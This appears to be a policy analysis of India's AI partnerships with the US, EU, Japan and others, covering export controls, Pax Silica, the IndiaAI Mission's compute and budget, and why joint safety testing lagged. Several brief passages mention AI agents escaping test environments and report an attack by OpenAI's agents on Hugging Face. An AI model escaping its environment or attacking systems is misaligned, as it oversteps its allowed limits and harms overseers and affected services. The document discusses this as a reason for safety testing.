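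*Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000* (Sahu and Rao, 2025) explains how India could have imported chips beyond the cap. An Indian data centre company with special US authorisation could have installed up to 100,000 H100s in 2025 and 320,000 by 2027, without these counting towards the cap. It would have had to meet American security standards and avoid Chinese suppliers. Small buyers could have imported up to 1,700 H100s a year without a licence.

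Under this rule, India could also have doubled its basic allowance to 100,000 H100s by signing an agreement with the US government.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, dropped the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. India was one of those countries, but the decision covered all of them, and BIS did not cite any Indian promise as a reason.

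The withdrawal mattered more for India's later plans than for its needs at the time. In January 2025 the IndiaAI Mission was aiming for 10,000 to 18,000 GPUs, well under the usual estimate of the cap. A year later, the Indian company Yotta alone planned to install about 21,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. If each chip has about 2.2 times the processing power of an H100, as Sahu and Rao estimated for one Blackwell model, Yotta's order would have used more than 90% of the cap. Yotta could have applied for its own authorisation, but Sahu and Rao doubted that the US government would grant one without assurances from the Indian government.

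### The roadmap promised in February 2025

President Trump and Prime Minister Modi promised a roadmap for American-origin AI infrastructure in India while the cap was still due to take effect. This is the most specific promise on compute in the US-led texts, because it names a product and sets a deadline for it, the end of 2025. On security, the two leaders wrote about protecting the technology from unauthorised users.

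It is unclear whether the two governments finished the roadmap. The partnership text they signed a year later includes a reference to TRUST, the two leaders' technology initiative, but none to a roadmap. They may have completed one without publishing it, or replaced it with the new text. Raja Mohan (2026), in *India and the United States*, writes of "the turbulence of 2025" in the technology relationship, so a delay would not be surprising. On this evidence, the roadmap has reached the first step of the delivery scale.

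### Pax Silica and the AI Opportunity Partnership

The US launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the UK. It is meant to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. By August 2026 it had 25 members, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank.

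India joined Pax Silica on 20 February 2026, during the summit in New Delhi. The text it signed, the Government of Lithuania's *Pax Silica Declaration*, describes trustworthy AI systems as essential to members' security and prosperity, but the initiative works mainly on supplies.

On the same day, MeitY's S. Krishnan and two American officials, Jacob Helberg and Ambassador Sergio Gor, signed the India–US AI Opportunity Partnership as an addendum, according to Gulf Today's *India joins US-led Pax Silica coalition, signs joint statement on AI partnership* (2026). The governments said they intended to support industry partnerships and investment in data centres, and to cooperate on "development and access to compute and processors for AI". They did not specify a number of chips, an amount of money, an office or a date. The full text is in Kerala Kaumudi's *Crucial joint announcement; India and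 the US emerging as key strategic partners* (2026).

The governments had much less to say about AI safety. They wanted to move beyond "the paralysis of fear", and described failure to lead in AI, rather than the technology's advance, as a significant risk. They mentioned "secure and trusted AI ecosystems" once, as something businesses would build under light regulation, and did not mention testing models.

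So far, the partnership has mostly led to talks. At a US–India forum on AI and emerging technology in May 2026, State Department official Bethany Morrison said Washington wanted countries in the region to have world-class technology (Rediff, 2026). At the Pax Silica summit in Washington in June, Krishnan received the unwritten assurance about continued access. *India Hopeful on Continued AI Access After US Assurance* (Patel, 2026) reports that Krishnan also argued that India should not depend too much on any single source.

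At that summit, 35 countries signed a multilateral version of the partnership. In the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs), they say they intend to work together to "expand access to AI compute", which is slightly stronger than the promise in India's own text to cooperate on access. Four months after India signed a special addendum, dozens of other countries had a similar promise, though neither text entitles any country to chips.

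The clearest sum of money announced alongside India's entry into Pax Silica was for smartphones. The State Department launched a $200 million package to bring secure, affordable phones to the Indo-Pacific region, according to The Asia Group. This could help people use AI, but it wouldn't help an Indian laboratory train or test a large model.

### The San Francisco Declaration

At a Pax Silica meeting on 15 November 2026, India signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US. The US State Department presents the declaration as the step from shared principles to a working partnership, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026).

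The signatories of the AI supply-chain declaration agreed to protect sensitive technologies (such as software, components and technical knowledge) and critical infrastructure (such as ports, power networks and communications) from theft, illegal transfers and hostile control. They also recognised the importance of mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies, but Makhana Mornings' *India's new AI supply-chain declaration reaches beyond the chip* (2026) points out that the text gives India no investment, manufacturing contract or automatic access to controlled technology.

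The signatories plan to set up working groups, and the State Department proposed five areas for them. The American texts use the term "super intelligence" for advanced AI.

- policy frameworks that favour innovation
- adoption of advanced AI in important sectors
- supply chain cooperation, from chips to finished applications
- "safe harbours" and hubs for supply chain security
- the security and resilience of advanced AI

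The third area is closest to compute, and the fifth is the most promising for safety. A group on AI security could study how AI agents break out of test environments or how well a model resists attackers, but it may concentrate on protecting chips, code and data centres, given the emphasis on theft and hostile control. Six of India's nine co-signatories belong to the international evaluation network, so if the group took up model testing, India would be working with several of the governments that ran the joint exercises it missed.

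Only three weeks had passed by early December, so the lack of a known meeting means little. The funding is also unsettled. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) describes a proposed $250 million fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama, and raises questions about how both will be financed and monitored. Neither is a commitment to supply India with compute.

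Signing the declaration didn't protect a country from new export controls. On the day of the signing, BIS (2026) announced a rule on remote access to advanced chips. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to five more countries because the chips could end up in China, with an exception for some American-owned buyers. One of the five is Singapore, which had just signed the declaration and was a founding member of Pax Silica. India is not on the list, but it is hard to credit its Pax Silica membership for that when Singapore is a member too.

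The rule took effect on 19 November and formally removed most of the old AI Diffusion Rule, eighteen months after BIS stopped enforcing it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It could still affect Indian data centres, because suppliers now need a licence to provide chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will rent out more than 12 million TPP, or roughly 760 H100s, to companies based in China or certain other countries. In October, the Indian government was preparing to let the Mission's providers sell computing power to customers worldwide. Those providers will have to check who owns their foreign customers.

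### Where India's computing power comes from

The IndiaAI Mission gets its chips through auctions in which companies bid to supply GPUs at an hourly price. The lowest bid for each type of GPU sets the rate. The companies buy and run the machines, and the government subsidises approved users. In the first round, ten companies agreed to supply 18,693 GPUs, including 12,896 H100s. After three rounds, the average price was about ₹115 per GPU per hour, and an H100 cost around ₹140.

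The government told Parliament in August 2026 that the Mission had 15 approved providers and had approved a total of 9.318 million subsidised GPU hours for 237 projects. The Mission had also ordered a large AI computer for a government data centre in Delhi. Business Standard counted 14 successful bidders in October, one fewer than the government's count of providers, possibly because the two sources counted differently.

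The approved hours are a small share of the available capacity, enough to keep 38,000 GPUs busy for about ten days. This comparison probably understates how much the chips are used, because providers also have paying customers and the total may exclude the 20 Indian foundation models that the government supports separately. But a senior official also told Business Standard that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now".

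The government's solution is to promise the providers more business. In a new bidding round for 10,000 GPUs, it will buy five years of computing time in advance and then give it to start-ups, researchers and others as they apply. In February it announced a plan to buy 20,000 more GPUs, and it is unclear whether the 10,000 are among them.

India also has publicly funded supercomputers for general research, including weather forecasting and healthcare. By September 2026, the National Supercomputing Mission had installed 40 machines with a combined capacity of 68 petaflops (68 thousand trillion calculations per second), according to Prokerala's *India's supercomputing capabilities expanding to support AI, weather forecasting, scientific research* (2026).

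Private companies have announced much larger projects. The table compares the main sources of compute, including plans from the February 2026 summit, some of which may not go ahead.

| Source | Computing power | Who provides it |
|---|---|---|
| IndiaAI Mission | About 38,000 GPUs in February 2026 | Indian companies, with a government subsidy |
| National Supercomputing Mission | 68 petaflops in September 2026 | Indian government |
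| Yotta and Nvidia | About 21,000 GPUs planned | Private companies |
| Neysa | More than 20,000 GPUs planned | Private investors led by Blackstone |
| OpenAI and Tata Consultancy Services | 100 megawatts of data centre capacity planned | Private companies |
| G42, Cerebras and partners | 8-exaflop supercomputer planned | Companies and public bodies from the UAE, the US and India |

The last project comes closest to providing compute through a foreign partnership. G42, an Emirati technology company, plans to build the supercomputer with the American chipmaker Cerebras, an Abu Dhabi AI university and C-DAC, an Indian government computing centre. Universities, start-ups and government bodies in India would be able to use it. If it opens on those terms, it will have expanded Indian researchers' access to compute more than any of the US-led texts has so far. There is no evidence yet that the machine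 is running.

Investors pledged more than $250 billion for infrastructure around the time of the summit, but Nachiappan notes that these pledges are not binding. Some American commitments came before the partnership with Washington. Google repeated its existing plan for a $15 billion AI hub in Visakhapatnam, and Microsoft emphasised commitments it had already made.

### Whether the agreements delivered compute

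A compute project reaches the last step of the delivery scale only when people can use the machine or computing time. The table includes the IndiaAI Mission's domestic programme for comparison.

| Step | Roadmap, February 2025 | AI Opportunity Partnership | San Francisco Declaration | G42 supercomputer | IndiaAI Mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Responsible body named | Not established | No | Working groups proposed | Yes: G42, C-DAC and partners | Yes: MeitY |
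| Money committed | Not established | None stated | None for India | Not established | Yes |
| Activity held | Not established | Talks, but no known compute project | None identified | None identified | Yes: several bidding rounds |
| Compute available | None identified | None identified | None identified | None identified | Yes |

The domestic programme has completed every step, while the three US-led texts are at the first. Crediting the partnership with the fourth step for its talks would be generous, because officials discussed access but there is no known project to provide it. The G42 supercomputer, the Japanese memorandum on computing access for AI developers and the EU's clause on testing are at the second step. The agreements have therefore produced no better results on computing power than on safety.

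The dates also make it unlikely that the agreements produced India's public supply. The IndiaAI Mission was eleven months old when Trump and Modi promised their roadmap, and it already had its 38,000 GPUs by the time India joined Pax Silica. The partnership and the San Francisco Declaration came too late to explain those chips.

The partnership with Washington may still have encouraged companies to build large data centres by making them more confident that they could buy chips in three years' time. If the US had kept the 2025 cap, an agreement could also have brought India tens of thousands of extra H100s. But once BIS dropped the cap, Indian companies could buy most of the chips they needed without their government negotiating access.

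Crediting an agreement with delivering computing power would require evidence that links the two, such as a US licence granted under the partnership, a shared budget or a machine that one government provided for the other's researchers. Until there is such evidence, the best reading is that India's own budget and private investors funded the supply, and that its growth coincided with the US-led promises.

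This supply is already large enough for some safety work. A machine with eight H100s could run either of the open models that the AI safety institutes tested in February 2025. Renting the machine for a week at the Mission's subsidised price would cost about ₹188,000, less than a thousandth of the Mission's five-year budget for safe and trusted AI.

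## Why the partnerships centred on compute, talent and inclusion

Renting a machine for a small safety test would cost the IndiaAI Mission very little, so a shortage of chips can't be the main reason why India and its partners have not tested models together. Of six other explanations, three concern India's priorities, its lack of a staffed testing body, and its diplomacy. The other three concern the companies that control the models, the interests of partner governments, and a worldwide change in how governments talk about AI. Most people who hold these views were explaining Indian policy or the February 2026 summit, not the agreements, but each view implies something about what the agreements should contain and can be checked against them.

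### Access as the larger risk

The simplest explanation is that the Indian government worried more about missing out on AI than about AI causing harm, and asked its partners for help with the first problem. Officials rarely said this directly, but MeitY came close when it told the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology that a few countries increasingly held the world's AI models and computing power, and that Indians should not become "passive consumers of AI developed elsewhere". The Committee found that compute, skills and datasets were the three basic barriers to using AI at scale in India. In February 2026 MeitY's top official, S. Krishnan, said the true value of AI lies in how widely it benefits society, according to Asianet Newsable's *IndiaAI Mission building inclusive AI ecosystem for societal impact* (2026).

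The Mission's budget is better evidence than these statements, because dividing up money forces a ministry to choose.

| Component | Five-year allocation (₹ crore) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Innovation Centre, for building Indian models | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Start-up financing | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| FutureSkills, for training and fellowships | 882.94 | 8.5% |
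| Application development | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Datasets platform | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Overheads and contingency | 102.69 | 1.0% |
| Safe & Trusted AI | 20.46 | 0.2% |
| Total | 10,371.92 | 100% |

The amounts come from MeitY's *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024), a reply to an MP who had asked how the government was using the money. The reply lists allocations but no spending. The Committee's report gives the same figures under "Total Expenditure", but they are planned allocations over five years. The government allocated 223 rupees to compute and five to the Mission's overheads for every rupee it allocated to safety.

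These ratios exaggerate the difference in concern. GPUs are expensive and a university project on bias is cheap, so a government that cared equally about both would still spend far more on chips. The Mission's list of expected outcomes is better evidence of the difference. It includes at least 10,000 GPUs, 25 applied AI projects, 1,050 funded start-ups and support for 500 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers. The safety outcome, "tools, checklists, etc", is the only one of the seven without a number.

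Many of the Mission's foreign deals match the best-funded parts of its budget, as would be expected if priorities drove the partnerships. Under the start-up component, the Mission arranged for ten Indian AI companies to spend four months at Station F, a start-up campus in Paris, in a programme designed by the business school HEC Paris. In January 2025 it signed an MoU with Microsoft to train 500,000 people by 2026. Its later memorandum with Japan's economy ministry supports AI developers and includes access to computing resources.

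Priorities can't explain all of the delay in safety work, some of which probably comes from slow spending across the whole Mission. The Mission spent only ₹19.24 crore in 2024–25, its first full financial year, according to the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026). That is less than the five-year allocation for safety alone. For 2025–26 the government cut its estimate from ₹2,000 crore to ₹800 crore, and it budgeted ₹1,000 crore for 2026–27. Even if it spends both amounts in full, the Mission will have used about 17.5% of its money after three of its five years. A parliamentary panel also found slow spending in other MeitY programmes, including incentives for chip factories, according to ThePrint.

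### India's approach to AI rules

India's domestic policy fits the same order of priorities. In November 2025 MeitY released the India AI Governance Guidelines, which set out seven principles, or "sutras", including "Innovation over Restraint" and one that combines safety with resilience and sustainability. According to the government press office's summary, *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Press Information Bureau, 2026), the guidelines recommend a governance group, a committee of technical and policy experts, and an AI Safety Institute, which the government had already announced in January 2025.

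The government relies on general laws to address most AI harms. The Information Technology Act of 2000 applies to AI as to other software, and the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 covers the personal data that AI systems use. MeitY told the Committee that it considers AI in terms of "user harm or derived user harm". Its most specific AI rules concern deepfakes. In 2026 it amended the rules for online platforms to define and regulate synthetic content, according to the Press Information Bureau. An earlier draft called for platforms to label such content and embed information about its origin.

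This approach gives officials a reason to work with foreign partners on deepfakes, data protection and child safety, but much less reason to test an unreleased model, which has no users to harm yet. "Derived" harm might include harm to people who have never used a model but are attacked with it, but MeitY did not explain the term to the Committee.

### No staffed counterpart

A foreign testing institute needs someone in India to agree on methods, handle the model and approve the results. The capacity explanation is that India had no one to do this, because the IndiaAI Safety Institute had not formally started work as an institution by October 2026. People who called for a proper institute that autumn hold some version of this view, as does Lalitagauri Kulkarni, who argued in *Time to evaluate AI's risks to institutions amid growing strategic concerns* (Business Standard, 2026) that India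 should build institutions able to assess frontier models and decide when they are safe enough for Indian conditions.

Cooperation generally went better where India had an established counterpart, as would be expected if capacity was the obstacle. The Department of Science and Technology had worked with British funders for years, and the two sides could set up a telecoms funding call with deadlines. The EU's testing clause depended on a safety institute that was still being set up, and there is no known activity under the clause.

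But many people in India wanted to do the work. The Mission received more than 2,000 responses to its first call for Responsible AI projects and selected eight. Its second call, in December 2024, also drew far more proposals than it selected, according to the Press Information Bureau (2025). The themes of that call included risk assessment and tools for stress-testing models under extreme conditions. Many of the rejected proposals may have been weak, and few of the applicants had probably tested a frontier model. Still, an institute looking for partner laboratories would have had many candidates to consider.

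Advanced training was moving more slowly. In early 2025 MeitY said it had selected three doctoral students for the Mission's fellowships, against the target of 500 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers. This shortage limits the design of difficult tests, but it matters less for translation, annotation and local fraud scenarios of the kind Kenya contributed to the international evaluation network.

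An agreed test would have stalled in 2026 for lack of staff, but that shortage was partly the result of the government's earlier choice of priorities. Singapore turned an existing university centre into its safety institute, and India could have done the same at one of its technology institutes.

### Developers and governments that control access

The companies with the most capable models are mostly American, and they and Washington decide who may use the restricted ones. On this view, India could promise to evaluate frontier models with Japan or the EU, but neither partner could provide them. MeitY's complaint that AI is concentrated in a few countries is consistent with this explanation. Kulkarni argues more directly that the restrictions on Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed that such models had become a matter of economic and strategic power.

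The explanation fits CERT-In's long wait for Mythos well. India asked for it repeatedly and at a high level, so the delay wasn't due to lack of interest. The explanation also helps show why the India–Japan clause on trusted access reads like a request to a third party.

Distance from the developers doesn't explain why India took no part in the network's tests of models that anyone could download. It isn't always decisive for other models either. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested leading American models, including Mythos Preview, because it had a specialist team that a developer could trust with the model. This points back to capacity as an explanation.

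### What the partners wanted

An agreement also has to suit the other government. At the New Delhi summit, the Americans were openly selling their country's AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told the other governments that "the gold standard in AI is made in America", according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), a commentary by participants from the American think tank. He presented American chips and models as a way for independent countries to gain "strategic autonomy", a phrase Indian diplomats have long used about their own foreign policy.

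The American government backed the speech with its AI Exports Program, which helps partner countries build "sovereign" systems on American chips, cloud services and models while keeping sensitive data at home. At the summit, officials presented a scheme to include partner countries' leading AI firms in the export packages, a Tech Corps within the Peace Corps to help with deployment, and new finance from agencies such as the Export-Import Bank. With all this to offer, the United States would naturally want an agreement about infrastructure, which is what it signed with India.

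The best evidence that the partners' priorities shaped these agreements comes from two texts India signed in early 2026. On 27 January it agreed with the EU to expand AI testing and evaluation. On 20 February it signed a partnership with the United States that doesn't mention testing models. India's budget, staff and foreign policy were the same on both dates, but its partners had different priorities. The European AI Office oversees rules for general-purpose models, so testing is part of its job, while the US government wanted to promote exports and light regulation.

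The United States chose to lead with exports in its dealings with India, even though it has its own body for evaluating AI and mentioned an initiative on secure standards for AI agents at the summit. The difference between governments therefore isn't simply whether they care about testing.

Japan needed skilled workers and wanted to depend less on American and Chinese systems, so talent and language models were fairly obvious subjects for cooperation with India.

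Britain's motives are harder to establish. Its recent projects with India match young British AI companies with large Indian customers, and major equipment makers contribute to its telecoms centre. These projects suggest a government seeking growth and investment, but British officials may have proposed safety work that India declined. Britain also coordinates the evaluation network and has led joint tests with Singapore and others, so British interests alone can't explain the lack of joint tests with India. Something on the Indian side, or in the relationship, must have made a difference.

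### India as a voice for developing countries

Nachiappan explains the summit as diplomacy. In his account, the Indian government wanted developing countries to have a say in AI rules instead of receiving them from richer countries. Talking about access, affordability and languages served that aim, because it presented AI as a means of development and made it harder to equate governance with restriction. It also let India shape international norms without accepting a binding global regime.

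The summit's design fits this account. Its themes were people, planet and progress, and about 300,000 people attended, whereas the first summit, in Britain, was a closed event about risks. Krishnan said the openness was deliberate. The same week, India, Italy and Kenya launched an initiative to help African countries adopt AI on their own terms.

Safety has a small place in the governments' final declaration from the AI Impact Summit (2026). One of its seven themed parts, "Secure and Trusted AI", is two paragraphs long. In it, governments recognise the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policies that enable innovation. They also recognise the Trusted AI Commons. The words "safety" and "risk" do not appear in the declaration.

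Diplomacy explains well why this text is so broad. The published list of endorsers has 89 names, including the United States, China, Russia, Iran and the EU, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91. India would probably have lost some of these endorsers if the text had included a demanding clause on testing frontier models, and it had good reason to keep them because, as host, it wanted to speak for much of the world.

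The desire for autonomy is a less convincing explanation for the bilateral agreements. If autonomy were the motive, India would have kept its distance from clubs led by rich countries. It did stay outside the evaluation network, but it joined the US-led Pax Silica during the summit and agreed to work on testing with the EU. The network's joint exercises also compare ways of testing models and don't bind anyone to rules, so joining would have threatened India's independence less than relying on foreign chips and models. Nachiappan considers that reliance a real risk for India's idea of sovereign AI.

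India may have emphasised inclusion because it cares about access or because it wants to lead developing countries. Its public statements do little to show which, since either motive would lead it to talk about inclusion. Its budget slightly favours the first explanation. Two years before the summit, India's domestic plan put compute, models and start-ups far ahead of safety, and India might have spent its own money differently if inclusion had been mainly a message for foreign audiences.

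### The move from "safety" to adoption and security

Another possibility is that India followed an international shift away from the language of safety, which an agreement from 2026 would naturally reflect. Brookings describes how the focus of the AI summits moved from safety in Britain in 2023 and South Korea in 2024 to "action" in Paris in 2025, and then to adoption and development in New Delhi. The American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the international network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025.

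The declaration's wording reflects this change. The summit's working group on the subject was called "Safe & Trusted AI", like the IndiaAI Mission's own safety component, but the declaration says "Secure" instead of "Safe". The new wording was already in a draft that EU delegations received on 10 February, according to the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). Who asked for it isn't public. India uses "safe" freely at home, so it had no obvious reason to object to the word. The change may have been a concession to the United States, which refused to join the Paris statement a year earlier but endorsed this one, though the draft doesn't prove it.

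India gave AI safety a low priority before other governments moved in that direction, so the international shift does not easily explain the focus of its partnerships. The Cabinet approved the Mission's budget in March 2024, four months after the British summit and two months before the one in Seoul. International interest in AI safety was then near its height, but India gave safety only 0.2% of the budget. In 2023, the G20 leaders' declaration from New Delhi had already called for a "pro-innovation" approach to AI governance, as the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology later told Parliament.

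The bilateral texts do not fit a simple decline in governments' interest in safety, since the two that mention model evaluation, with the EU and Japan, are the later ones. The change in fashion explains the vocabulary of summits better than the technical work, which the evaluation network continued under its new name. The growing emphasis on security does match the clause in the Japan text on models with cyber capabilities.

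### Whether language, child safety and fraud count as safety

Some Indian officials would dispute the premise of all these explanations, that India did little on safety. They could fairly say that foreign critics have defined safety as the study of frontier models and then faulted India for working on something else.

Their case starts from harm that is already happening. The Ministry of Home Affairs told the Committee that criminals were using AI to clone voices, make deepfake videos, write phishing emails and build fake banking apps. It was especially concerned about AI-generated images of child sexual abuse and fake images used for blackmail. India has more than 900 million internet users, many of them new to the technology, so a convincing fake can deceive many people. Modi's AI framework, MANAV, includes trust and safety alongside legality, and he has linked them to deepfakes and the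 health of democratic debate.

Languages belong on the list because a safeguard that works only in English offers little protection in India. In the institutes' joint tests, safeguards that held in English sometimes failed in Telugu. Finding these failures is safety research, and institutes in richer countries are badly placed to do it alone.

Some of this work is already international. The Indian government computing centre C-DAC built an AI tool that screens reports of child abuse material arriving through the US-based National Center for Missing & Exploited Children before they go to Indian police. The tool falls outside technical AI safety cooperation because it uses AI to fight crime rather than testing AI systems. But it directly addresses harm to children, which few of India's AI agreements do.

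The reply is that a government cannot learn from any of this whether a model can help someone attack a power grid or build a weapon, or whether an agent will escape its test environment. Those questions need different tests, in which evaluators push a model to the limit of its abilities before many people can use it, often with specialists in the dangerous field. Police complaints are useful for measuring fraud because fraud is common, but not for judging the risk of a disaster that has not happened yet.

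The International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio presented in New Delhi, covers this second kind of work. According to Brookings, it discusses thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments, in which a developer promises specific protections if a model reaches a certain level of capability. A model could cross such a threshold even if it passed every test of fairness and Hindi grammar.

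The reply also comes from within India. Kulkarni worries that attackers could use frontier models to find and exploit weaknesses in systems such as the Unified Payments Interface, telecoms and health care. The distinction between everyday fraud and frontier risk may not matter much to someone whose bank has been hacked.

Multilingual failures, fraud and child abuse are safety problems in their own right, but work on them can't replace tests for severe risks. The two kinds of work can overlap. An evaluator who asks a model in Telugu for help with a cyberattack is testing for both a severe risk and a language gap, and India would be unusually well placed to contribute to such tests.

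The disagreement over definitions matters for deciding what India should do next, but it explains rather little of what has been missing so far. If India and its partners had simply preferred the subjects in the broader definition to frontier testing, there should be joint Hindi benchmarks, shared data on AI scams or projects on protecting children from chatbots. There are few signs of any. The Japanese and French texts mention child protection without assigning anyone a task, and the Telugu tests went ahead without an Indian institute. Within India, the Mission's projects on bias and deepfakes all come under the component with 0.2% of the budget, although the Home Ministry and others spend their own money on cybercrime.

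### Signs of change in 2026

Indian officials began to talk about advanced models differently in 2026, it seems mainly because of cyberattacks. Kulkarni reports that the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, identified AI as a new form of operational risk in its Financial Stability Report. On 7 October, Sudeep Shrivastava, the IndiaAI Mission's chief operating officer, called for India to join international talks on AI safety rules. He cited Mythos and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, both of which showed a "dire need" for regulation and guardrails, according to Business Standard's summary of his remarks. He also said innovation remained one of the Mission's main concerns.

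The next day the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month. IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) quotes him calling safety "the most important point". His examples were still mostly about deepfakes. He also wanted the paper to cover skills and make sure nobody is left behind, and he expected industry to take the main responsibility for managing the risks. The paper was to be the foundation of a "techno-legal" framework combining technical tools and law, according to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026).

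On 23 October Vaishnaw went further and said AI's risks now justified a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). Months earlier, the government had said India did not need a general AI law at that stage. Mathrubhumi (2026), a Malayalam newspaper, also reported that consultations would start within weeks.

The consultation paper missed its deadline. On 6 December, four weeks later, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry blamed recent developments in advanced AI models. The delay came amid worldwide concern about AI and encryption. The ministry's explanation may be partly an excuse. But a paper about deepfakes and skills would not need rewriting because a new model had become better at mathematics or hacking, so officials may now want the rules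 to cover frontier models as well.

Vaishnaw was planning domestic rules and Shrivastava wanted a seat in negotiations, neither of which is cooperation with a foreign partner. But by December 2026 the Indian government had a stronger motive to test frontier models than it had when most of its agreements were written.

### Which explanations the evidence separates

Some of the explanations fail on particular facts, which makes it possible to narrow them down.

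| What needs explaining | Explanations that fit | Explanation that fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Safety's 0.2% share of the Mission's budget in March 2024 | India's priorities | The worldwide move away from "safety", which came later |
| Testing in the EU text but not in the American one, four weeks apart | The partners' interests | India's capacity, which was the same both times |
| No Indian role in tests of freely downloadable models | India's capacity, priorities or diplomacy | Developers' control of access |
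| CERT-In's long wait for Mythos | Control by the developer and its home government | Lack of Indian interest |
| "Secure" instead of "Safe" in the declaration | The change in fashion, or American preferences | India's priorities, since it uses "safe" at home |

The content of each text probably depended most on the foreign partner's interests. India accepted a testing clause when the EU wanted one, which suggests it had no objection in principle. Delivery depended more on India, because even the EU's clause needed an Indian office with staff and instructions to carry it out.

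The evidence can't show which of India's own reasons mattered most. Its institute may have had no staff because the government gave testing a low priority, or because it wanted an institute but was slow to build it. The Mission's slow spending on compute makes the second explanation quite believable. India's absence from the evaluation network is equally ambiguous.

American interests are also hard to separate from the worldwide change in fashion, because the United States did much to cause that change. One would expect a softer declaration whether India was following the trend or trying to keep the United States involved.
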